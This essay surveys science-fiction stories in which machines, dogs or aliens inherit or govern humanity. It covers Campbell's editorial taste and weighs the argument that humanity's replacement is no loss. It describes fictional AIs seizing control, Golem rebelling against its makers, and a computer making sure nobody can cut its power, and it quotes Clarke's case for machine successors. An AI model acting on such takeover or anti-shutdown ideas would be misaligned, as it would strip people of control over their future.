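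He needs six months to learn to walk, talk and eat. He can no longer measure things as he used to, and he can't hear Solcom and Divcom without help. Presumably he will also die, though as a self-repairing cube he might have put off death indefinitely. The story's title hints at his mortality. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *For a Breath I Tarry* (2018) explains that it comes from a poem by A. E. Housman, whose speaker stays only for a breath before the wind scatters him again.

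In exchange he can laugh and be lonely, and he can end the war between Solcom and Divcom. When they ask him which of them is the rightful controller of the Earth, he says both and neither, gives each a hemisphere, and orders them to stop wrecking each other's work. Then he recites Housman to Beta over the radio and offers her a pair of hands, which she accepts.

Before the transfer, Frost had asked Solcom what the rebuilding was for. Solcom could say only that Man had ordered it. Frost worked out that its purpose must have been to give people somewhere to live, and asked what good a house was with nobody in it. Curiosity did more for him than for the globes on Neptune because he was curious about humans, the one subject that could give him other motives.

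Frost is a benevolent heir, unless he is simply a human being rather than an heir. His body comes from strangers and most of his ideas come from books, but humans get theirs in much the same way. Solcom and Divcom only look like heirs, since they spent thousands of years obeying the same order by destroying each other's bridges.

### Free machines that wait for orders

Zelazny's machines would obey a human at once but have none to obey. The machines in Aldiss's "But Who Can Replace a Man?" are also briefly free of human control, and they enjoy it more. The story appeared in *Infinity Science Fiction* in June 1958, according to Author Wars' *But Who Can Replace a Man?* Aldiss reprinted it a year later as "Who Can Replace a Man?" He also used it in *Galaxies Like Grains of Sand* (1960), a fix-up that SF Encyclopedia's *Aldiss, Brian W* describes as a loose future history.

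A farm machine called a field-minder discovers one morning that no orders have come from the city. It discusses this with a penner, a clerical machine. They can talk because both have class-three brains. Class ten is the lowest, and the lower a machine's class, the more literal and less useful its answers. They ignore a machine called a locker that stands beside them throughout.

The penner reasons that the men must have broken down, because the radio works and somebody would have replaced a broken machine, whereas nobody can replace a man. The field-minder goes further and concludes that "we have replaced man."

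The machines have kept a human class system, and they defer to rank in place of understanding. When the field-minder asks what happened to the humans, the penner says that they wore out the soil and died of a diet deficiency. The field-minder, whose job is growing food, asks what a diet deficiency is. The penner doesn't know either. It is repeating what it heard from the radio operator, which has a class-two brain.

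Soon the machines in the city are fighting one another. A small group of them sets off across country to live on its own, and in the mountains they meet a starving man. When he tells them to get him food, they call him master and hurry to obey.

The machines fetch the man food, as a kind heir would, but they do it out of obedience. If he had told them to burn the last of the seed, they would presumably have hurried to do that too. The robots in del Rey's "Instinct" at least discovered that they wanted to serve. Aldiss shows only that his machines need orders and will take them from the first person who speaks, so they seem like heirs only until someone gives them an order. They also may not help the man much, because any food they find will probably have grown in the soil that starved everyone else.

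### Lem's robots and the palefaces

In Stanisław Lem's *Fables for Robots* (1964) and *The Cyberiad* (1965), robots have won their freedom from humans and spread across the planets. EBSCO's *The Cyberiad by Stanisław Lem* describes their society as feudal, with kings and princesses. The stories imitate folk tales and are full of wordplay. In an example from Culture.pl, a machine on the Moon is instructed to perform an *elektroskok* (electric jump), but a transmission error changes the word to *elektrosmok* (electric dragon), and an electric dragon appears and threatens the planet.

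Humans survive in these stories mostly as a nasty legend among robots, who call them palefaces. Rothfork, in *Lem*, retells a robot account of their peculiar habit of stuffing objects into the bottom of their faces. Robot scholars have suggested that this drains off excess venom, is a ritual of destruction, or is plain greed. The dog historians in *City* reason about humans in much the same way, but without malice.

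In one tale from *The Cyberiad*, Princess Crystal has taken a fancy to palefaces, or humans, so Prince Ferrix disguises himself as one to court her. Then somebody brings in a real human, who is so much uglier that the disguise no longer works. The princess makes them duel, and Ferrix crushes the man easily. Seeing a real paleface has cured her of her fancy, so she marries the prince.

The Polish poet and critic Stanisław Barańczak, whom Culture.pl cites, compared Lem's tales to mock-heroic poems, which apply the grand style of epics to small or silly subjects. The joke in the tales is that the robots behave just like humans. They have kept monarchy, duels, courtship and contempt for foreigners, and the foreigners they most despise are the humans who passed these things on to them. This is value continuity, but as with Radius in *R.U.R.*, the robots kept much that humans might have preferred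 to lose. They are humanity's heirs, but they are not benevolent towards humans, at least on the rare occasions when they meet one.

### A computer that loses interest

Golem XIV, the supercomputer Lem invented in the early 1970s, knows humans far better than the fable robots do but is hardly more attached to them. The American military builds it to plan wars. It rebels, turns to philosophy, and for a time limits its own growth so that it can still lecture to people. Its lecture on humans appeared in 1973, and Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII* dates its lecture about itself to August 1981. Golem eventually leaves the human world, and Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls its departure inexplicable.

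In the lecture on humans, Golem argues from evolution that organisms exist to copy their genes, rather than genes existing to build organisms. Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* credits Lem with this idea of the selfish gene a few years before Richard Dawkins published his book on it. Golem also argues that evolution has not been improving its products. It admires algae, which live directly on sunlight, more than the animals that came later and have to hunt for food. It concludes that people have no special reason to be proud of how they turned out. Golem considers human emotions and the morality of the Gospels redundant, and advises people who want to go further to "abandon the human being".

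Golem's conclusion about emotions doesn't follow. Affection may well exist because it helped to spread genes, but it could still be worth having. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says that he shares many of Golem's views about the accidental origin of humans but not its view of human feeling. He had come to think that a brain could exist without a personality, so Golem regards taking on any particular character as a constraint on its mind. In a letter quoted by Lem.pl, he also calls it convenient to have an "iron mouth" for his most brazen thoughts.

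Golem is in roughly the same position as Frost when he walked round an art gallery and reported that he could find only shapes and pigments. Unlike Frost, who concluded from this that he lacked something, Golem is sure that it lacks nothing.

Owczarek (2019), in *Rozum wyzwolony* ("Reason Set Free"), treats Golem as an example of the technological singularity, the point after which machine intelligence grows beyond what people can follow. But humans still have the Earth, and Golem inherits only the language and logic its makers gave it, having used reason to reject the rest. Unlike the guardian machines in "The Evitable Conflict", Golem explains its reasons to the people concerned while they can still understand them.

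### A forest that grew from sea rafts

If organisms serve the code they carry, the same might be true of any machine that copies itself. Anderson had already developed this idea in "Epilogue", published in *Analog* in March 1962 and reprinted in *Explorations* (Anderson, 1981). The story opens with a hunter called Zero, whose real name is a set of radio pulses. Zero lives in a cave with One, who is building their offspring and needs parts and power. The forest outside is made of alloy and silicate. Accumulators take the place of plants and turn black plates towards the Sun. Motiles take the place of animals, and Zero is tracking a large one that saws slabs off the accumulators.

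The blog post *How Robotic Evolution Began* (2013) explains how the machines originated. Humans built solar-powered rafts that took minerals from sea water, delivered them to depots on shore, and assembled more rafts. Life on Earth died out, but the rafts kept going. Radiation altered the designs they carried, and some of the faulty copies did better than the originals, for instance by taking metal from other rafts. Over hundreds of millions of years, their descendants moved onto land and split into different kinds.

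The rafts stopped serving humans because faulty ones multiplied faster than working ones, not because anyone misunderstood an order or any machine decided to stop. Suppose an ordinary raft gathers enough metal in a year for one new raft and one delivery, so the number of rafts doubles every year. A faulty raft that never finds the depot can build two new rafts instead, so its line triples every year. If it starts as one raft in a million, its descendants outnumber all the others after 35 years. Even if the faulty line gains only one per cent a year on the rest, it outnumbers them in about 1,400 years.

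People built the rafts to make deliveries, but the deliveries used metal that could have gone into making more rafts, so any line that stopped delivering would spread. While humans were alive, they could have scrapped those rafts. After humans died out, nothing kept the rafts delivering. Copying as accurate as Diaspar's would have preserved the deliveries, but it would also have prevented the forest from developing.

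*Epilogue* (2013), another post on the same blog, reports that Anderson credited the rafts to a suggestion by the mathematician John von Neumann in *Scientific American*. Edward Moore's 1956 article in that magazine, "Artificial Living Plants", is probably a closer match. It proposed self-copying factories that would use sea water, air and sunlight. Campbell argued at length with Anderson that things "couldn't work out that way", but bought the story.

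The blogger doubts that machines that could already copy themselves would need to evolve males and females. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because living things could also copy themselves before they evolved sex. The male hunting while the female waits in the cave probably reflects the attitudes of 1962 more than natural selection.

Three billion years after it left, a starship called the *Traveler* comes home with about a hundred people on board. Zero sees one of its boats land and raises the alarm. He and his neighbours, who call themselves persons, can share thoughts by radio, and they quickly agree to attack. If the thing is dangerous, they must destroy it or drive it off, and if it is harmless, they will divide it up for parts.

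Yet Zero is easy to like. On his way to spy on the boat, he notices how beautiful the morning is and wishes One were there to see it. His people have rituals, science and poetry. They would be better company than Golem, though they have kept nothing of humanity. Selection removed the purpose that people gave the rafts and much later produced affection, presumably because creatures that raise their young together do better if they care about each other. Unlike Williams's robots, Zero's people clearly share these values with humans only by coincidence.

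Zero's people have inherited the planet through what this report calls complete value loss, but the result isn't bleak. They are innocent, because they had no part in the end of humanity. They only look like benevolent heirs, since any kindness they have is for one another. The humans have to find another world, and they know of six suitable stars within fifty light-years.

The publisher's description of Anderson's *To Outlive Eternity* (2007), a later collection, calls the story's setting "a world inherited by robots, where humans are unwelcome". At first, however, the humans seem too unimportant to be unwelcome. When Zero catches three of them in the forest, he thinks their boat is the visitor and they are its equipment.

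## Magazine editors and the preference for human superiority

Campbell argued at length that the machines in Anderson's "Epilogue" could not have evolved as they did, and then bought the story. The purchase doesn't fit very well with the common suspicion that he favoured stories in which humans surpass other intelligences, and that this made stories about benevolent heirs scarce.

There is good evidence that editors preferred stories of human superiority, but much less that stories about benevolent machine heirs were scarce. An editor who prefers one kind of story can still print plenty of another, and the writers he rejects can submit their work elsewhere.

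John W. Campbell's taste mattered more than most editors'. He edited *Astounding* from September 1937 until his death in July 1971. Uncanny Magazine's *The Most Powerful Force*, an essay by his biographer Alec Nevala-Lee, explains that the magazine's owners were rich enough to let him pay the highest rates in the field. He also paid on acceptance, while other editors often paid only on publication. In February 1941 he told spare-time writers that a short story would earn them a couple of new suits, and a novel a new car. He wanted scientists and engineers with other jobs, partly because they were more willing than professional writers to revise a story to his orders.

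### "Homo Sol"

The best witness to this preference is Asimov, who sold Campbell "Homo Sol" in 1940. In the story, a federation of humanlike aliens is about to admit Earth, whose people are far behind everyone else. But a psychologist named Tan Porus discovers that humans panic in mobs, fight as a single unit, and turn everything into weapons, including twenty-two harmless gadgets they saw in an alien museum. A military commander warns that contact has given the Federation one new civilisation to learn from on top of more than 280, a gain of about a third of one per cent, but has doubled the number humans can learn from. He expects humans to annex the Federation if it leaves them alone for two hundred years.

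In *The Early Asimov* (1972), Asimov recalls that this sort of plot particularly appealed to Campbell, who liked humans to beat more advanced species through daring, a sense of humour or "a ruthless ability to kill when necessary". Asimov had to revise the story twice before Campbell bought it, and Campbell then inserted several paragraphs without consulting him.

Asimov doesn't describe the inserted paragraphs. A blog post, *The Homo Sol Trilogy of Isaac Asimov*, assumes they emphasized human superiority, which is plausible, since Campbell had wanted the revisions for the same reason. The commander's speech about car factories that install a complete set of machine tools and rip it out six months later sounds more like Campbell than Asimov, but that is only a guess.

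The printed story is also less flattering to humans than Asimov's complaint suggests. Porus arranges a trade mission of trained psychologists from two species that happen to look like Zeus and Demeter, and a colleague predicts that humans will be "putty" in their hands. Humans will probably become dominant one day, but cleverer beings will secretly manage them for the next two centuries. Campbell apparently didn't mind humans having guardians, as long as humans had the brighter future.

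Asimov suspected that Campbell's feelings about humans and aliens reflected his feelings about people on Earth, and that Campbell saw white Americans of northwest European descent as the natural explorers and victors. They argued about this for years, though Asimov adds that Campbell never did anything unkind and never made him uncomfortable about being Jewish.

To avoid another quarrel like the one over "Homo Sol", Asimov imagined a galaxy where humans are the only intelligent species and set his *Foundation* series there, though he thought such a galaxy very unlikely. The critic Sam Moskowitz praised him for inventing it, but Asimov says he only wanted to avoid choosing between adopting views he found repugnant and failing to sell a story, which he also found repugnant.

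Asimov largely stopped writing about aliens for about ten years because of Campbell's preference for human superiority. This is the clearest case of that preference making a kind of story scarcer, and it happened without Campbell having to reject anything. If other writers avoided benevolent heirs for the same reason, there is no way to count the stories they didn't write.

Asimov kept writing about robots, though. He sold Campbell eight of the nine stories in *I, Robot*, and in the last of them the Machines quietly run the world.

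Asimov wrote two follow-ups to "Homo Sol". "The Imaginary" has the same psychologist but no humans, and Campbell rejected it in eight days. Asimov thought the lack of a clash between humans and aliens probably counted against it, but Frederik Pohl, who was editing a rival magazine, also rejected it, so it may just have been a weaker story. In "The Hazing", human students outwit the aliens who kidnap them. *Thrilling Wonder Stories* printed it in 1942, so Campbell evidently wasn't the only editor who would buy a story in which humans win.

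### Aliens are not machines

*The Father of Science Fiction*, an essay by a longtime reader, describes the same tendency as a house style, in which humans were usually cleverer and more inventive than aliens with better technology. This concerns aliens, as does most of what Asimov reports, so it may not apply to machines.

One well-known story that Campbell refused, Asimov's "Victory Unintentional", does involve robots. Three robots land on Jupiter, whose inhabitants regard all other species as vermin and plan to wipe out humanity. The robots are unharmed by heat, cold, poison and radiation. The Jovians mistake them for humans, take fright, and swear eternal peace. Campbell replied with the formula for butyl mercaptan, C₄H₉SH, a foul-smelling compound. Asimov, a graduate student in chemistry, understood him to mean that the story stank. *Super Science Stories* ran it in August 1942.

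Campbell rejected the story with a formula and gave no reasons, and a preference for human superiority could explain either a refusal or an acceptance. The Jovians surrender to humanity, which Campbell should have enjoyed, but only because they have mistaken machines for people, and real humans would have lost. He may instead have thought the story was one joke stretched too far. He had no objection to menacing Jovians, since he had already printed its predecessor, "Not Final!"

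One reason to expect Campbell to have treated machines differently from aliens is that aliens who surpass humans are rivals, while people can take some credit for the machines they built. Campbell had used this idea in "The Last Evolution", where F-2 promises to carry on in humanity's name.

Campbell was also not especially attached to humans as they are. Nevala-Lee writes in Literary Hub's *The Man Who Made Science Fiction What It Is Today*, an extract from his biography of Campbell, that Campbell's ultimate aim was to turn his writers and readers into "a new kind of human being", who would lead to the superman. In that sense, he hoped for an heir of sorts to humanity.

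So it may be more accurate to say that Campbell wanted the future to belong to humans, or to something they had made or become. That would include nearly all the machines in heir stories and the people who become Lopers in *City*, but exclude Clarke's Overlords and probably Simak's ants.

### The two disputed tales in *City*

Campbell printed seven of the eight tales in *City*, which counts against the view that he kept out stories about humanity's heirs. Critics have nevertheless found signs of his disapproval in what happened to the remaining tale and to "Desertion".

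Simak sent "Desertion" to Campbell in July 1943, but it did not come out until November 1944, after three other stories set earlier in the same future. David Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, learned of the delay from Simak's journals and could not explain it. Sýkora quotes Wixon as saying the story "was held for later publication". Wixon points out that nothing in it suggests a series, so there would have been no reason to hold it unless somebody had already seen that it would lead to "Paradise".

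Sýkora goes further and says that Campbell at first refused the story. He suggests that a man willingly giving up being human conflicted with Campbell's view of humanity's role. He offers this only as a hypothesis, and thinks the two men's letters might settle it.

If Campbell disliked "Desertion", it is hard to explain why he printed "Paradise" in June 1946. In "Desertion" a handful of men and a dog give up their old bodies, and in "Paradise" nearly everyone follows, so he should have disliked the second story even more. Sýkora suggests that Campbell may have accepted a compromise, because in "Aesop" the last free humans get another world, where human history can start again. But "Aesop" came out eighteen months after "Paradise", so it can't explain why Campbell bought the earlier story unless Simak had told him what was coming.

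A more mundane explanation is that Campbell may have had more good stories than pages. SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr* records that wartime paper shortages closed *Unknown*, the fantasy magazine he also edited, in 1943, the year "Desertion" arrived. Campbell paid on acceptance, so a cheque to Simak from 1943 would mean that he bought the story promptly and then held it.

The eighth tale, "The Simple Way", appeared in *Fantastic Adventures* in January 1951 as "The Trouble with Ants", according to a website on the history of Gnome Press, which published the book. Some references wrongly place it in *Astounding* with the others. Howard Browne edited *Fantastic Adventures*, which had a much weaker reputation than *Astounding*.

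When asked about the refusal many years later, Simak recalled Campbell writing that they had had enough of the series. "I never argue with an editor," he added. Silverberg reports that other writers, less trusting or more familiar with Campbell's prejudices, suspected that Campbell refused the story because it held so little hope for the humans on Earth. Silverberg also wonders whether Campbell just found the story too bleak and inconclusive to end a famous series.

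The readers' ratings give the suspicious writers some support, since editors don't usually tire of a series that has just been rated first. "City" came fourth in its issue, "Huddling Place" and "Census" came second, and "Aesop" came first, ahead of an instalment of a long-awaited novel by E. E. Smith.

But the plot doesn't support them very well. Most humans leave in "Paradise", and Jenkins takes away nearly all the rest in "Aesop", so the sleepers in Geneva are almost the only people left on Earth who could be without hope. The dogs lose the planet. When Jenkins wakes a human, the man immediately suggests slow poison, which would solve the problem and is a fair example of the ruthlessness that Asimov says Campbell admired. Jenkins then keeps the solution to himself. If Campbell did object to the ending, he may have minded Jenkins's silence more than the ants.

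Simak doesn't seem to have held a grudge, since he wrote "Epilog" for an anthology in Campbell's memory. Without Campbell, he probably wouldn't have written the *City* stories at all. He had drifted away from science fiction in the mid-1930s and returned when Campbell became editor, and Sýkora cites a friend who heard him say several times how much Campbell had influenced him. According to the Gnome Press website, when Campbell finally allowed a robot on the cover of *Astounding*, he chose one from a *City* story.

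### Williamson's sequel and Clarke's early stories

Campbell sometimes influenced stories before they were written. After "With Folded Hands" he wanted a sequel, and he reportedly suggested that people whose hands had nothing to do might develop the powers of their minds instead. He had long been interested in psychic research, and according to SF Encyclopedia he probably heard of J. B. Rhine's experiments in the field while he was a student.

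Campbell seems to have acted on this preference when he thought of a way for humanity to fight back after Williamson had left it beaten. The result was "...And Searching Mind", which Risingshadow's *With Folded Hands... And Searching Mind* describes as a three-part serial of 1948 that Williamson rewrote as *The Humanoids*. It has rebels with psychic powers, as Campbell wanted, but the humanoids win. The hero ends up grateful to them, possibly because they have altered his mind. McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, sums the novel up as a takeover of the world by benevolent robots and finds in it a deep ambivalence about reason. Although Campbell had pushed Williamson towards a human victory, he still printed the serial in *Astounding*.

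The first story Clarke sold to Campbell was closer to the editor's taste. In "Rescue Party", which *Astounding* ran in May 1946, aliens hurry to save a few humans before the Sun explodes, but find the Earth empty. The whole human race has already set out for another star in primitive rockets. The aliens' captain jokes that his side had better be polite to such determined people, since it outnumbers them by only about a thousand million to one. The story adds that nobody finds the joke funny twenty years later.

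Campbell turned down two of Clarke's longer stories from the same years. *Against the Fall of Night* went to *Startling Stories* in 1948. Several other editors also refused "Guardian Angel", about Karellen and Stormgren. Clarke's agent then had the writer James Blish change the ending without telling Clarke, and *Famous Fantastic Mysteries* printed the story in April 1950.

*Against the Fall of Night* is poor evidence of editorial prejudice against heirs to humanity, because it ends with humans recovering the courage to face the universe. "Guardian Angel" is better evidence, because its humans live under aliens who surpass them in everything, and by the end they are no closer to catching up. But if several editors refuse the same story, one editor's philosophy is probably not the main reason.

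### Twenty-one stories

To help test whether benevolent heirs were scarce, the table shows who printed them. It lists stories from earlier sections, except those mentioned only in passing, in which another kind of being succeeds humans or governs them for their own good. All first appeared in an English-language magazine while Campbell was alive. An asterisk marks a story that Campbell refused.

| First printed | Story | Magazine | Editor | Heir or guardian |
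|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1932 | Campbell, "The Last Evolution" | *Amazing Stories* | T. O'Conor Sloane | Machines |
| November 1934 | Campbell, "Twilight" | *Astounding* | F. Orlin Tremaine | Machines |
| October 1935 | Campbell, "Night" | *Astounding* | F. Orlin Tremaine | Machines |
| April 1938 | Del Rey, "The Faithful" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Dogs |
| September 1938 | Williams, "Robots Return" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Robots |
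| February 1944 | Del Rey, "Though Dreamers Die" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Robots |
| November 1944 | Simak, "Desertion" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Lopers |
| June 1946 | Simak, "Paradise" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Lopers |
| November 1946 | Simak, "Hobbies" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Dogs |
| July 1947 | Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Guardian machines |
| December 1947 | Simak, "Aesop" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Dogs |
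| March–May 1948 | Williamson, "...And Searching Mind" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Guardian machines |
| November 1948 | Clarke, *Against the Fall of Night*\* | *Startling Stories* | Sam Merwin | A mind without a body |
| April 1950 | Clarke, "Guardian Angel"\* | *Famous Fantastic Mysteries* | Mary Gnaedinger | Guardian aliens |
| June 1950 | Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Guardian machines |
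| January 1951 | Simak, "The Simple Way"\* | *Fantastic Adventures* | Howard Browne | Ants |
| January 1952 | Del Rey, "Instinct" | *Astounding* | Campbell | Robots |
| November 1956 | Asimov, "The Last Question" | *Science Fiction Quarterly* | Robert A. W. Lowndes | A computer |
| June 1958 | Aldiss, "But Who Can Replace a Man?" | *Infinity Science Fiction* | Larry Shaw | Machines, briefly |
| March 1962 | Anderson, "Epilogue" | *Analog* | Campbell | Evolved machines |
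| March 1966 | Zelazny, "For a Breath I Tarry" | *New Worlds* | Michael Moorcock | Machines |

Campbell printed twelve of the eighteen stories here that came out after he became an editor. Without the guardian stories, he printed nine of fourteen. If each series counts once and *City* counts as his, he printed eight of thirteen. His share is about two-thirds on each count.

Campbell printed nine of the ten heir stories on the list that appeared between 1938 and 1948, when he had most power over the field, but only three of the eight from 1950 onwards. SF Encyclopedia dates the end of *Astounding*'s dominance to the arrival of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in 1949 and *Galaxy* in 1950, which fits the table quite well.

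This does not show that heir stories were common. Rogers's estimate of about 2,100 stories in thirty years works out to seventy a year, so Campbell would have printed roughly 1,600 by 1960. The table lists eleven of those, fewer than one in a hundred. But whether that counts as scarce depends on what another editor would have printed, and the obvious comparison is with Tremaine, who ran the same magazine for about four years before Campbell.

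Tremaine printed two heir stories in four years, or one every two years, and Campbell wrote both of them. As an editor, Campbell printed twelve in thirty-four years, or about one every three years. The difference between these rates is too small to mean anything. An editor printing at Campbell's rate would average about 1.4 such stories in four years, and would print two or more by chance about 40 per cent of the time.

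The list is also biased in both directions. It consists of stories that people still read, and Silverberg notes that the small book publishers of the early 1950s drew heavily on *Astounding*. Heir stories in cheaper magazines were less likely to be reprinted in books, so Campbell's share may look larger than it was. But the list also can't include stories that Campbell refused and nobody else bought, or stories that writers dropped because they expected him to refuse them.

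A dozen stories are enough to disprove the strong version of the claim, that Campbell would not print benevolent heirs, but they don't show whether another editor would have printed fifteen or fifty. Answering that would require counting such stories in a few complete years of *Astounding* and its rivals.

Campbell's preference may show in which heirs he printed. Del Rey's dogs mourn humans almost as gods, his robots in "Instinct" are eager to serve one, and his robots in "Though Dreamers Die" carry out a dead man's wish. Humans are extinct or nearly so in all three stories, but their heirs are still devoted to them, so a reader who liked to see humans as superior could enjoy these stories very much. Simak's dogs are the main exception. By "Aesop" they have forgotten humans and behave better than humans ever did, and Campbell printed that story too.

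### Other editors

If Campbell's taste had been the main obstacle to heir stories, many should have appeared in magazines he didn't edit. They did appear there, but often for practical reasons.

Sam Merwin needed a long story for every issue of *Startling Stories*, usually one he could call a complete novel, and *Against the Fall of Night* was about the right length. Robert Lowndes ran *Science Fiction Quarterly* on one of the smallest budgets in the field and could not match Campbell's rates. He got "The Last Question," Asimov's favorite of his own stories, from Asimov, whom he had known since they were young fans in New York. It is unclear whether Campbell ever saw the story.

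Horace Gold of *Galaxy* and Anthony Boucher of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* make a better test, because they were Campbell's strongest rivals and had different tastes. Gold liked satire and stories about how societies work, and Boucher wanted good prose and was happy to print fantasy. Gold did reopen one subject that Campbell had closed. Asimov had avoided writing about aliens since the trouble over "Homo Sol", but he returned to them with "Hostess" in the May 1951 *Galaxy*.

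The table includes no stories from Gold's or Boucher's magazines. A thorough search of those magazines would probably find some machine heirs, but writers clearly did not produce many famous ones once they had other magazines to sell to. By then, writers could also publish original science fiction as books. Uncanny Magazine mentions the growing demand for such books, and Clarke published *Childhood's End* that way in 1953.

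Part of the explanation may be that these stories are hard to write. Readers like to have somebody to follow, and an heir story usually has no people left in it. Campbell solved this problem in "Twilight" and "Night" by sending a man from an earlier time to look around, while Simak used a butler and some dogs as his characters.

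## Which heirs keep human values, and whether that is enough

Whatever editors wanted, writers disagreed widely about how much of humanity an heir would keep.

| Story | What happens to the humans | What the heir keeps | What is lost | How the heir got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" | Invaders kill them | Cooperation, and a promise to carry on human dreams | Imagination, probably | Design |
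| Campbell, "Twilight" and "Night" | They dwindle and die out | Curiosity | The reasons for being curious | A time traveller's order |
| Del Rey, "Though Dreamers Die" | A plague kills them | The hope of reaching the stars | All memory of humans | The last man's order |
| Simak, *City* (the dogs) | Most leave for Jupiter | The rule against killing | Nearly all knowledge of humans | Upbringing |
| Simak, *City* (the Lopers) | They change species | Memories and friendships | Human plans for the future | A change of body |
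| Asimov, "The Last Question" | They merge into a computer | The wish to restart the stars | Separate persons | A question, then a merger |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" | They live under guard | Concern for human safety | Liberty | A built-in directive |
| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" | They prosper | Concern for human welfare | Human control of the future | The Three Laws |
| Clarke, *Childhood's End* | The children join the Overmind and the adults die | Psychic power | Every visible attachment | Growth into a group mind |
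| Clarke, *The City and the Stars* | A computer stores and reissues them | Persons, with some of their memories | The urge to explore | Copying |
| Zelazny, "For a Breath I Tarry" | They die out | Human feeling | Everyone who could have taught it | Study, then a human body |
| Aldiss, "But Who Can Replace a Man?" | Nearly all starve | Rank and obedience | Any understanding of the work | Programming |
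| Lem, *Golem XIV* | They keep the Earth | Language and logic | Affection and human morality | Design, then its own reasoning |
| Anderson, "Epilogue" | They die out on Earth | Nothing | The purpose of the rafts | Copying with errors |

Remembering humans has little to do with sharing their values. Simak's dogs still live by a human commandment, though they have forgotten almost everything about people. Golem understands people very well but rejects their morality.

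The number of values an heir receives seems to matter more. The machines in "Night" received one trait, and Williamson's humanoids have several duties but let one override the rest. Few readers would choose to leave the world to either. The dogs, F-2 and Frost all picked up a mixture of values from long contact with people or their books, and each can apply a value to a situation nobody told them about.

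Copying preserves people better than it preserves their purposes, as in Diaspar. A merger might preserve everything, but nobody would be left outside it to confirm this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes the transcendence in Clarke's work as impersonal.

Heirs also look better once the humans are gone, because nobody is left to dispute their idea of kindness. AC, for example, looks better than the humanoids and the Machines.

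### The argument for a peaceful replacement

A reader who finishes *City* or "The Last Question" feeling consoled is probably relying on something like this:

1. What matters about humanity is its values or achievements, not its biology.
2. The heir carries them.
3. The change wrongs nobody.
4. So humanity's replacement is no loss.

Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who accepts all four steps concludes that terminal extinction need not be bad, as long as it isn't final.

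The argument has two slight problems. First, "values or achievements" covers very different inheritances. The dogs have the values but none of the achievements, whereas a museum with no visitors would keep only the achievements. Second, whether the change wrongs anybody has little to do with whether it is a loss, since a flood that destroys a library is a loss but wrongs nobody. The third step shows only that no one has grounds for complaint, so the first two have to show that nothing valuable disappears.

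### Clarke's and Asimov's essays

Clarke defended something like this conclusion in his own voice in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). The reader's notes *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke* trace the chapter to the July 1961 issue of *Playboy*, where its title was "Machina ex Deux".

Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces much of the chapter from a later edition. Clarke begins with the primates who first picked up sticks and stones. Tool use favoured those who could walk upright and use their hands well, so the tool users' descendants became less and less like them. In that sense, Clarke argues, tools invented man, and the primates who took them up "doomed themselves". He thinks this is about to happen again, except that this time the tool itself will be the successor. He grants that people have reason to worry from "the self-centred, human point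 of view", but he doubts that this will be the most important point of view for much longer.

Much of the chapter concerns whether such a machine is possible. Engineers could pack a hundred thousand electronic components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, about a million in the 1960s, and a hundred million or more in the 1970s. A brain fits ten billion neurons into a tenth of a cubic foot, about a thousand times the 1970s density. But electronic parts were already a million times faster, and Clarke thought that a computer as powerful as a brain might eventually be no bigger than a matchbox.

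This supports the claim that machines could become cleverer than people, but has no bearing on whether they would share human values. Shared values were supposed to make the conclusion comforting, yet Clarke, its best-known defender, expects elsewhere that machines won't have them. In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), he writes that our mechanical offspring will in the long run take up goals "wholly incomprehensible to us". Clarke (2003), in *Tomorrow’s Explorers*, makes the same prediction in nearly the same words.

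He seems to rely instead on the successor being more important than we are. Hardly anybody regrets that the primates gave way to humans, but the people making that judgment are the successors. The comparison is also weak because the primates raised the children who replaced them and could pass on whatever attachments they had, whereas nobody has explained how a tool such as a stone axe would inherit anything from its owner.

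Clarke also changed his mind about what would happen to humanity. In 1968 he imagined a small human population living lightly on a largely wild Earth, beside a machine culture in the deep sea or in orbit, much as the Amish live inside American society. He thought this could be stable for centuries. After that, the machines might leave for the stars, or humans might discover that their role was to create God. He illustrated the second possibility with Fredric Brown's "Answer", but left out the man the computer kills and wrote only that it made sure nobody could cut off its power before it replied.

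By 2003 he had concluded that the machines would leave Earth. He says that only creatures of metal and plastic may ever conquer space, because people can live unprotected in about half a billion cubic miles around the Earth's surface and almost nowhere else. He also says that intelligence has to begin with life, since metal ore could hardly turn into computers unaided, but that it may later do without life. Roal made the same case in "The Last Evolution" seventy years earlier.

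Clarke probably meant what he wrote in the 1962 chapter, since he came back to the idea at intervals for forty years. The chapter could be read as an exercise because he warns in his introduction that he describes each possibility as if the others did not exist, and that the chapters will therefore contradict one another.

Asimov put his view in the title of an essay, "And It Will Serve Us Right", which Author Wars' *And It Will Serve Us Right* dates to 1969. The title puns on a good computer that serves us and a bad fate that may serve us right. If humans deserve to lose their place, that would help to show that the change does not wrong the guilty. It would not show that nothing is lost, just as a deserved fine still costs money. The youngest humans alive at the time would also have done little to deserve the loss.

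Asimov may not have kept to one position either. In "Reflections on Personal Computers", he emphasises how different the skills of computers and brains are. Hayadan, an Israeli science website, compares this piece with an article of his that is in line with his fiction, and concludes that he had definitely changed his mind. If the skills are so different, an heir made of computers would continue some human achievements but have no talent for others.

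### Attachment to humanity itself

People don't usually love things only for their good qualities. Most of us would not swap an old friend for a new one who was kinder and funnier. The philosopher G. A. Cohen generalized this, arguing that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could exchange it for something somewhat better. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, places Cohen among those who think it is appropriate to value humanity itself in this way.

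Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should want as many happy lives as possible. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to try to sustain it.

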